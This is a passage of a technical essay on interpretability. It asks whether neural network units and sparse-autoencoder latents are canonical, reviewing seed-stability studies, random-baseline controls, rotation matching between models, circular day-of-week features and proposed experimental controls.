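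Larger autoencoders have the opposite problem. Suppose the inputs are shapes in three colours and three forms. A small autoencoder can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each form, with two active at a time. An autoencoder with nine latents can use one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. This is sparser, so the penalty favours it, even if colour and form are independent and the network handles them separately.

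To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

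The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the larger autoencoder's latents aren't simply sums of a few simpler ones. The objection about construction also applies to the second autoencoder, because it would produce some sparse description of any collection of directions. But the blue square example doesn't depend on the second autoencoder. A sparsity penalty can favour different latents at different dictionary sizes, so it can't determine one canonical set unless something else fixes the size. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

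### Changing the random seed

The most direct check is to train autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this with TopK autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two runs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

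Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. An interpretable latent therefore may not appear in another run.

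The overlap fell as the number of latents grew, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, the reverse of what Song and colleagues found on artificial data. The results probably differ because the artificial test gave the TopK autoencoder the correct k. Paulo and Belrose also suspect that the abrupt cut-off in the TopK rule leaves more places for training to get stuck. Earlier studies of GPT-2, including the one by Leask and colleagues, found that more than 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

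Features can be stable across training runs and still be wrong. If the sparsity penalty is lower for a single "blue square" feature than for separate "blue" and "square" features, every run may learn the combined feature even when the separate ones are correct.

Later studies are less pessimistic, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
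| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward | About 131,000 | Share of latents matched by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feed-forward | 32,768 | Share of latents matched by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Share of latents matched by decoder | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | A language model | Not comparable | Average cosine of matched latents | 0.80 |

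Song and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.80 and argue from it that the right design can achieve high consistency. But this average doesn't mean that 80% of the latents match. Nearly all of them could match fairly well, or most could match perfectly and the rest poorly.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention substrings and punctuation. To compensate for this lower activity, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the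 language model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

Even the unstable latents weren't random, since a classifier trained to recognise them by their directions in one run did nearly as well in another. The directions filled a similar part of the space each time, but each run divided that part up differently. Suppose one run finds directions for three perpendicular features, and another finds three blends of them, with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in different orders. The blends are also perpendicular and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the runs appear to share no features.

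The canonicality test applies here too, on a smaller scale. If different training runs learn different blends of the same directions, and all the blends reconstruct the activations about equally well, then the blends are as arbitrary as the axes the proposer complained about. For the latents that are stable across runs, something in the activations seems to rule out the other blends. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction error.

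### Random directions and untrained transformers

A latent could also be stable and easy to describe without showing anything about what the language model learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested this possibility on Gemma 2 2B with autoencoders whose decoder directions started random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

| | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
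|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damaging than they look. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still learn a lot, because it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature, compared with about 0.02 by chance. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but concept identification barely got worse. With tens of thousands of latents, one will often align with a concept by chance.

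In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models and compared the explanation scores of the autoencoders' latents. The scores overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smaller ones.

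The control was a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of every word. Its latents scored close to chance, so the method can't find a good description for arbitrary latents. The most likely explanation for the describable latents in a random network is that text itself is sparse. Any one word is absent from most positions in a text, and a random network still gives that word a recognisable vector. An autoencoder can then find a latent for that word, and such a latent is very easy to describe.

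The latents themselves support this. In the randomised models, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as we would expect from more abstract features, but the explanation score did not reflect this difference.

This weakens the reply to the objection about construction. Sparsity may well be a true hypothesis about the activations, and the latents may fit it much better than their mixtures do, but the sparse structure can come from the text alone rather than from training.

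### Features that match only after a rotation

The seed comparisons above all used a single language model. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, May 2026), a LessWrong post, compared separately trained models. It accompanies *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, in which an autoencoder trained on one small transformer worked on others only after a fitted rotation. McCann repeated the test with nine copies of Pythia-70m, each trained from its own seed.

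The autoencoder did badly when applied directly to another copy, with explained variance ranging from −2.11 to 0.75. A negative value means that always predicting the average would have been better. After a single rotation fitted to one batch of activations, the explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

This follows from the algebra of the loss if two models' activations differ by a rotation, since rotating the encoder and decoder to match would carry all the latents over. McCann concludes that the models learn the same features up to a rotation, which looks uniformly random. He asks readers to scrutinise the claim about randomness in particular. Nobody has yet tested the idea on models with ten billion parameters or more.

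The recovery is weak evidence that the features match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* includes a check with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance as the small transformers' activations but contained no sparse features. The autoencoder reconstructed this noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as on the rotated activations. Matching the main directions of variation is apparently enough for a high score.

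Comparing when each latent is active is more informative. McCann ran the same text through two copies of Pythia-70m and calculated how strongly each latent's activity in one correlated with its activity in the other. Before the rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of the latents had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers some of the correspondence between the two copies' latents, but the correlations are too weak to justify the word "universal".

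McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each copy of Pythia-70m and compared their decoder directions without rotating either set. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with one model's features being a randomly rotated version of the other's, since the best match in 512 dimensions would then typically have a cosine below 0.2.

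McCann thinks the decoders line up and only the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a rotation of the activations has to rotate the decoder too, or the reconstruction comes out in the wrong coordinates. A simpler explanation would be that the autoencoders started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions tend to stay close to where they start. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the autoencoders in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They think the shared seed could explain another group's success in matching latents between layers.

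Someone could check this by retraining the autoencoders from different starting weights and comparing the decoders again. This would take little compute, since McCann's whole study took about nine hours on one consumer graphics card. If the cosines were at chance before the rotation and well above chance afterwards, that would be much better evidence that the two models share features.

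## Deciding what a drop in performance shows

The proposer's inference from performance to meaning assumes that mixing a layer's units harms performance whenever those units mean something. Anyone who treats a drop in performance as evidence of meaning must also assume that mixing does no harm when the units mean nothing. A layer with two units is enough to show that both assumptions are false.

### Meaningful units that mixing doesn't harm

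Suppose the final layer of an image network has a unit c that is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and a unit d that does the same for dogs. A linear classifier reads the layer and answers "cat" if c − d is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Now mix the units into

p = 5c + 6d
q = 4c + 5d

A cat photograph gives (5, 4) and a dog photograph gives (6, 5). A refitted classifier can use 9p − 11q, which equals c − d, so every answer stays the same. Any other invertible matrix would also do no harm, so the layer fails the canonicality test even though its units are as meaningful as units can be.

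Both old units still exist as directions in the mixed space, since 5p − 6q equals c exactly and −4p + 5q equals d. After the mixing, though, neither can be read from a single coordinate.

If the mixing matrix isn't a rotation, the direction that represents a feature can be very different from the direction that detects it. A cat moves the mixed layer along (5, 4), but the weights that detect a cat are (5, −6), and the cosine between these two directions is only 0.02. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that this can happen in general, but not if both vectors have lengths close to 1. Here the lengths are 6.4 and 7.8. Two researchers could look for "the cat direction" in the same mixed layer, one by averaging the activations for cats and the other by training a classifier. They would agree if the matrix were a rotation, but here they could report directions almost at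 right angles.

### The proposer's best reply

The proposer could accept all of this, because by then the complaint was only about treating a single unit as special. Unit c is no more useful to the refitted classifier than any other direction that carries the same information, so the classifier's behaviour doesn't justify the claim that the network keeps its concept of a cat in unit c.

However many photographs we give the classifier, we can't tell from its answers whether (c, d) or (p, q) is the right pair of coordinates. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) studied this identifiability problem in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

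But a researcher can also examine the units themselves, not just the network's answers. In a layer of 256 units with randomly oriented axes, the unit closest to the cat direction would typically have a cosine of less than 0.2 with it. If a unit has a cosine of 0.95, something must have aligned the axes with the cat direction, even if mixing never changes the accuracy. So the proposer's question is a good one, but answering it requires comparing units directly with blends, as Network Dissection does.

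De Varda and colleagues made such a comparison with the residual streams of their 12 language models. They used random rotations to test whether an axis recurs in other networks or in brains and, separately, whether it matches a property people can name.

They matched the units of one Pythia model to those of the other models on 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the correlation fell in all 12 pairs. When they matched units to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, the rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The original axes also better matched linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

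De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. The original axes matched much less well than this rotation, so they call the original axes partially canonical. The best rotation had an unfair advantage, since they fitted it to each target separately and one set of axes may not suit all the targets. Still, the result is a problem for the 2015 proposal, which treats canonicality as a yes-or-no property, because axes can be better than random and still be far from the best available.

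### Meaningless units that mixing does harm

Suppose a network encodes four classes in a layer of two units, each 0 or 1. The read-out applies one threshold to each unit and looks up the resulting pair in a table.

| Class | Code | After mixing: sum | After mixing: difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Teapot | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The original read-out is 100% accurate. After mixing, we can put the two thresholds anywhere and rewrite the table, but two of the classes will always share a code. For example, if the threshold on the sum separates the cat from the rest and the threshold on the difference separates the bicycle from the rest, the teapot and the dog get the same code. If the classes are equally common, accuracy falls to 75%.

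The layer passes the canonicality test, although neither unit represents a meaningful category. One is on for teapots and dogs, and the other for bicycles and dogs. The difference between the two units, which is a blend, is the easiest of the four columns to describe because it is zero for animals and nonzero for objects. So mixing harmed the network while making one of its coordinates more meaningful.

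With only two units, the sum and difference are the worst case. Rotating by some other angle leaves a gap where a threshold can still recover a unit, but the gap is narrower and noise can fill it. In a code of eight or more units, a random rotation usually makes each new coordinate a blend of many units with similar weights, so no threshold on that coordinate can recover any one unit.

The proposer offered canonicality only as a necessary condition, so this example doesn't contradict the original comment. But it means that a drop isn't evidence of meaning unless mixing meaningless units would have caused a smaller one. The read-out determined the result both here and in the cat and dog layer. We could assign the four codes to the classes in any of 24 ways, some of them sensible, and the same mixing would lower performance by 25 points every time. In the cat and dog layer, the refitted classifier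 would also have lost nothing if the units had been meaningless.

Trained networks contain units a bit like those in the code. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in the image network InceptionV1 that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. Another unit in the language model GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, words such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, occur even in a privileged basis.

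Black and colleagues explain how a network can use units that respond to several unrelated things. Suppose unit A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and unit B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car wheel sets both A and B to 1, so a later unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5) outputs 0.5. A cat ear activates only A, so the later unit outputs 0. A layer of units like A and B can pass the canonicality test even though none of them has a single meaning, because later layers rely on the overlaps between units and on cut-offs such as the 1.5 here.

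De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit may respond to several things and still be more selective for some information than a random blend of all the units would be. Polysemantic units therefore don't show that a layer's axes are arbitrary either.

### Keeping only what survives a change of coordinates

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suspects that neither single neurons nor directions are the right things to interpret. He explores what is left if an interpretation must survive any reversible change of coordinates, including nonlinear ones. For instance, we could describe a layer's activation vector by its length and a set of angles, as long as we change back before the next layer uses it. This standard would reverse the canonicality test, because anything that mixing destroys would not count as part of the meaning. The fact that the layer separates cats from dogs would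 still count, even though the cat unit would not.

A bottleneck is one kind of structure that remains in every coordinate system. For example, a layer may turn 512 numbers into another 512 while using only a 22-number summary of its input. We can detect this from the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, because its rank will be at most 22 for every input.

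Wentworth argues that near any single input, smooth reversible changes of coordinates preserve only the Jacobian's rank, because suitable coordinates for the inputs and outputs can turn the Jacobian into any other matrix of the same size and rank. Over larger regions, these changes also preserve some properties of shapes. For example, if the inputs that give a particular output form a circle, no smooth reversible change of coordinates can turn that circle into a line.

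Wentworth doesn't think this is enough. He guessed that bottlenecks would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and that shapes would add a little more. One big loss is that sparsity no longer tells us anything about the network, because with complete freedom to change coordinates we can always find some in which a layer's function looks sparse. He therefore wants a reason to allow fewer changes of coordinates. The option he found most promising is to rule out coordinates that would be completely different if the weights changed slightly.

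Even allowing only linear changes can be too much freedom. *Similarity of neural network representations revisited* proves this for layer-similarity scores that stay the same when either layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix. Suppose we show 500 images to two networks with 1,000 units per layer. If the activations in each layer have rank 500, the maximum, some invertible matrix turns one layer's activations into the other's exactly. Both layers must then have the same similarity score with any third layer, even if only one of the two networks is trained.

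### Letting the computation choose

Another approach keeps special coordinates but derives them from the network's computation. Black and colleagues start from the nonlinearities. Each later ReLU divides a layer's space into a part where that ReLU is on and a part where it is off. Together, the ReLUs divide the space into many regions, called polytopes. Within each polytope, the rest of the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector.

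In the four-class code, each class has its own region, so "both units on" means dog even though neither unit alone does. Each class still has its own region after mixing with compensation, because the regions move with the activations.

Black and colleagues think directions are reliable only within a limited range. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the network classified it as a cheetah. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, so Black and colleagues group neighbouring polytopes together.

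Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, look for axes instead. Whitening a layer leaves open how to rotate it, and they use the next layer to decide:

1. Whiten the layer's activations and drop directions that hardly vary.
2. Over many inputs, calculate how much each feature of the next layer changes with each whitened direction.
3. Rotate the axes to the right singular vectors of the resulting matrix. These are perpendicular directions ranked by their total effect on the next layer.
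4. Drop directions with no effect, and scale the rest by the size of their effect.

They start at the last layer and work backwards, so that each layer's axes depend on the features already chosen in the next.

The result doesn't depend on the neurons' own axes. If someone mixes the layer first, whitening undoes all of the mixing except a rotation Q. The matrix J from step 2 becomes JQᵀ, and its right singular vectors rotate by Q, so they give the same features as before, except that signs may flip and directions with exactly equal effects may mix with each other.

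Suppose c and d vary independently and equally in the cat and dog layer, and the next layer uses only c − d. The method then keeps c − d, or "more cat than dog", as the layer's only feature and drops c + d. On this view, neither of the two meaningful units is a feature, because the network never uses them separately.

The method worked fairly well on small networks. Bushnaq and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 60 units on CIFAR-10, reaching about 47% accuracy. In each layer, the method found one direction that separated animals from vehicles. Principal component analysis, which ignores the next layer, spread this distinction over several directions.

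To check whether the network used this direction, they set the value along it to the average for the correct group, animal or vehicle. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The correction gives the network part of the right answer, so we should expect some improvement if the later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

The method mostly failed on GPT-2 Small. Its top four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the others were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions, an assumption that would be false under superposition.

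### Features that don't form a basis

Lucius Bushnaq, who led the theory behind that method, has since suggested that even if every feature is a direction, the features a network uses may not add up to its activations.

His example is a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of a layer. The 50 dimensions are attributes such as size and furriness, so "elephant" is a particular combination of them. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which may be the same one the model uses for houses.

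We can write the activation as a sum of animal features or as a sum of attribute features, but adding the two sums gives twice the activation. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then none of the coefficients equals the value that a circuit reads.

Some circuits will look complicated whichever description we choose. A circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections when described in terms of animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about elephants has fifty connections when described in terms of attributes.

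Some commenters replied that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, only of attributes that often occur together. For example, it couldn't represent an elephant and a rabbit that had identical attributes. Bushnaq accepts that limit but thinks certain combinations of attributes are still special because circuits respond to them. Someone who describes the network only in terms of attributes will struggle to find those circuits, as would someone who describes it only in terms of neurons.

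He presents this as a guess about real models, without measurements. If he is right, the canonicality test wrongly assumes that a layer has one set of axes, which is either special or not. Even our two-unit layer could violate that assumption. If one circuit reads c and another reads c + d to detect a pet in the picture, the network uses both features, and they aren't at right angles.

### Features that fill a plane

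Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds might be parts that never occur together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either of these ways.

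Their best examples come from the calendar, such as the days of the week, which they found arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. If Monday is at (1, 0), the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so we need the second to tell them apart. Rotating the axes only makes other days hard to tell apart by a single coordinate.

Independent component analysis can't choose the axes here either. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the kurtosis of a coordinate is 1.5 at every angle, so no direction stands out by that measure.

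Engels and colleagues also showed that models use the circle. They asked 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with one from a question about the other day. The circle is therefore a meaningful feature that the models use, even though neither of its coordinates means much alone. Under the proposal, this would count against the representation, although it is normal for a circular feature.

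The circle probably comes from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The main directions of such a table are waves around the year. A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same length always have equal weight, so the text determines the plane they span, but any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane describes the table equally well.

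Whether the circle is continuous is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that clock times moved the activation in Llama 3.1 8B by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had similar effects. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

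Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. These states give the plane seven special directions, but they can't all be axes because a plane has only two.

Larger shapes may exist too. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that a matrix can recover the positions of stars and other objects on the celestial sphere from the activations of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. In six of them, the typical error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees. A sphere takes three coordinates, and astronomers use several sets of axes for the sky.

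### What each result supports

The table lists what each combination of site, adaptation and score allows us to conclude, assuming a random rotation.

| Site | Adaptation | Score | A drop supports | No drop supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer | None | Accuracy | Later layers expect their inputs in the original arrangement | The network makes little use of the layer |
| After a nonlinearity | Exact compensation | Accuracy | A mistake in the code, or rounding | Nothing, because the algebra guarantees it |
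| After a nonlinearity | Later layers retrain | Accuracy | The learning method favours the original axes, or needs longer | Later layers can undo the rotation |
| Before a nonlinearity | Later layers retrain | Accuracy | Training fitted the features to the units' cut-offs, if an untrained layer shows no drop | The task doesn't need these axes, or doesn't need the layer |
| Residual stream | The whole model trains with the rotation built in | Prediction error | The training procedure needs the original axes | The model can learn without them, though training may still create special ones |
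| Any layer | A tree or L1-penalised read-out trains on few examples | Accuracy on new data | A few coordinates hold most of the answer | The answer is spread over many coordinates |
| Any layer | None needed | Match with named concepts | Units fit those concepts better than blends do | Units are no easier to name, though the concepts may still have directions |
| Any layer | None needed | Match with another network's units | The two networks' axes are related | The measure found no shared axes |
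| Sparse-autoencoder latents | The decoder compensates | Sparsity | The latents are a sparser description, as training required | The autoencoder found no sparse description |

Only the row about named concepts bears directly on the proposer's question about meaning, and its answer is relative to a list of concepts.

### Controls to run

Most of the alternative explanations for a result have a cheap control:

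- **Permute the units instead of rotating them**, with the same retraining. If performance falls as far, the cause isn't blending.
- **Retrain without any mixing.** This separates the effect of the rotation from the effect of extra training.
- **Rotate an untrained copy of the layer.** If that does as much damage, the result isn't about what the network learned.
- **Remove the layer.** If the network hardly needs it, surviving a rotation means little.
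- **Stretch the axes without blending them**, if the mixing matrix isn't a rotation.
- **Use two read-outs**, one whose learning method is unaffected by rotation and one whose method isn't. If they disagree, the result depends on the reader.
- **Repeat with several random rotations, and search for the best one.** The original axes may beat every random choice and still be a poor choice.
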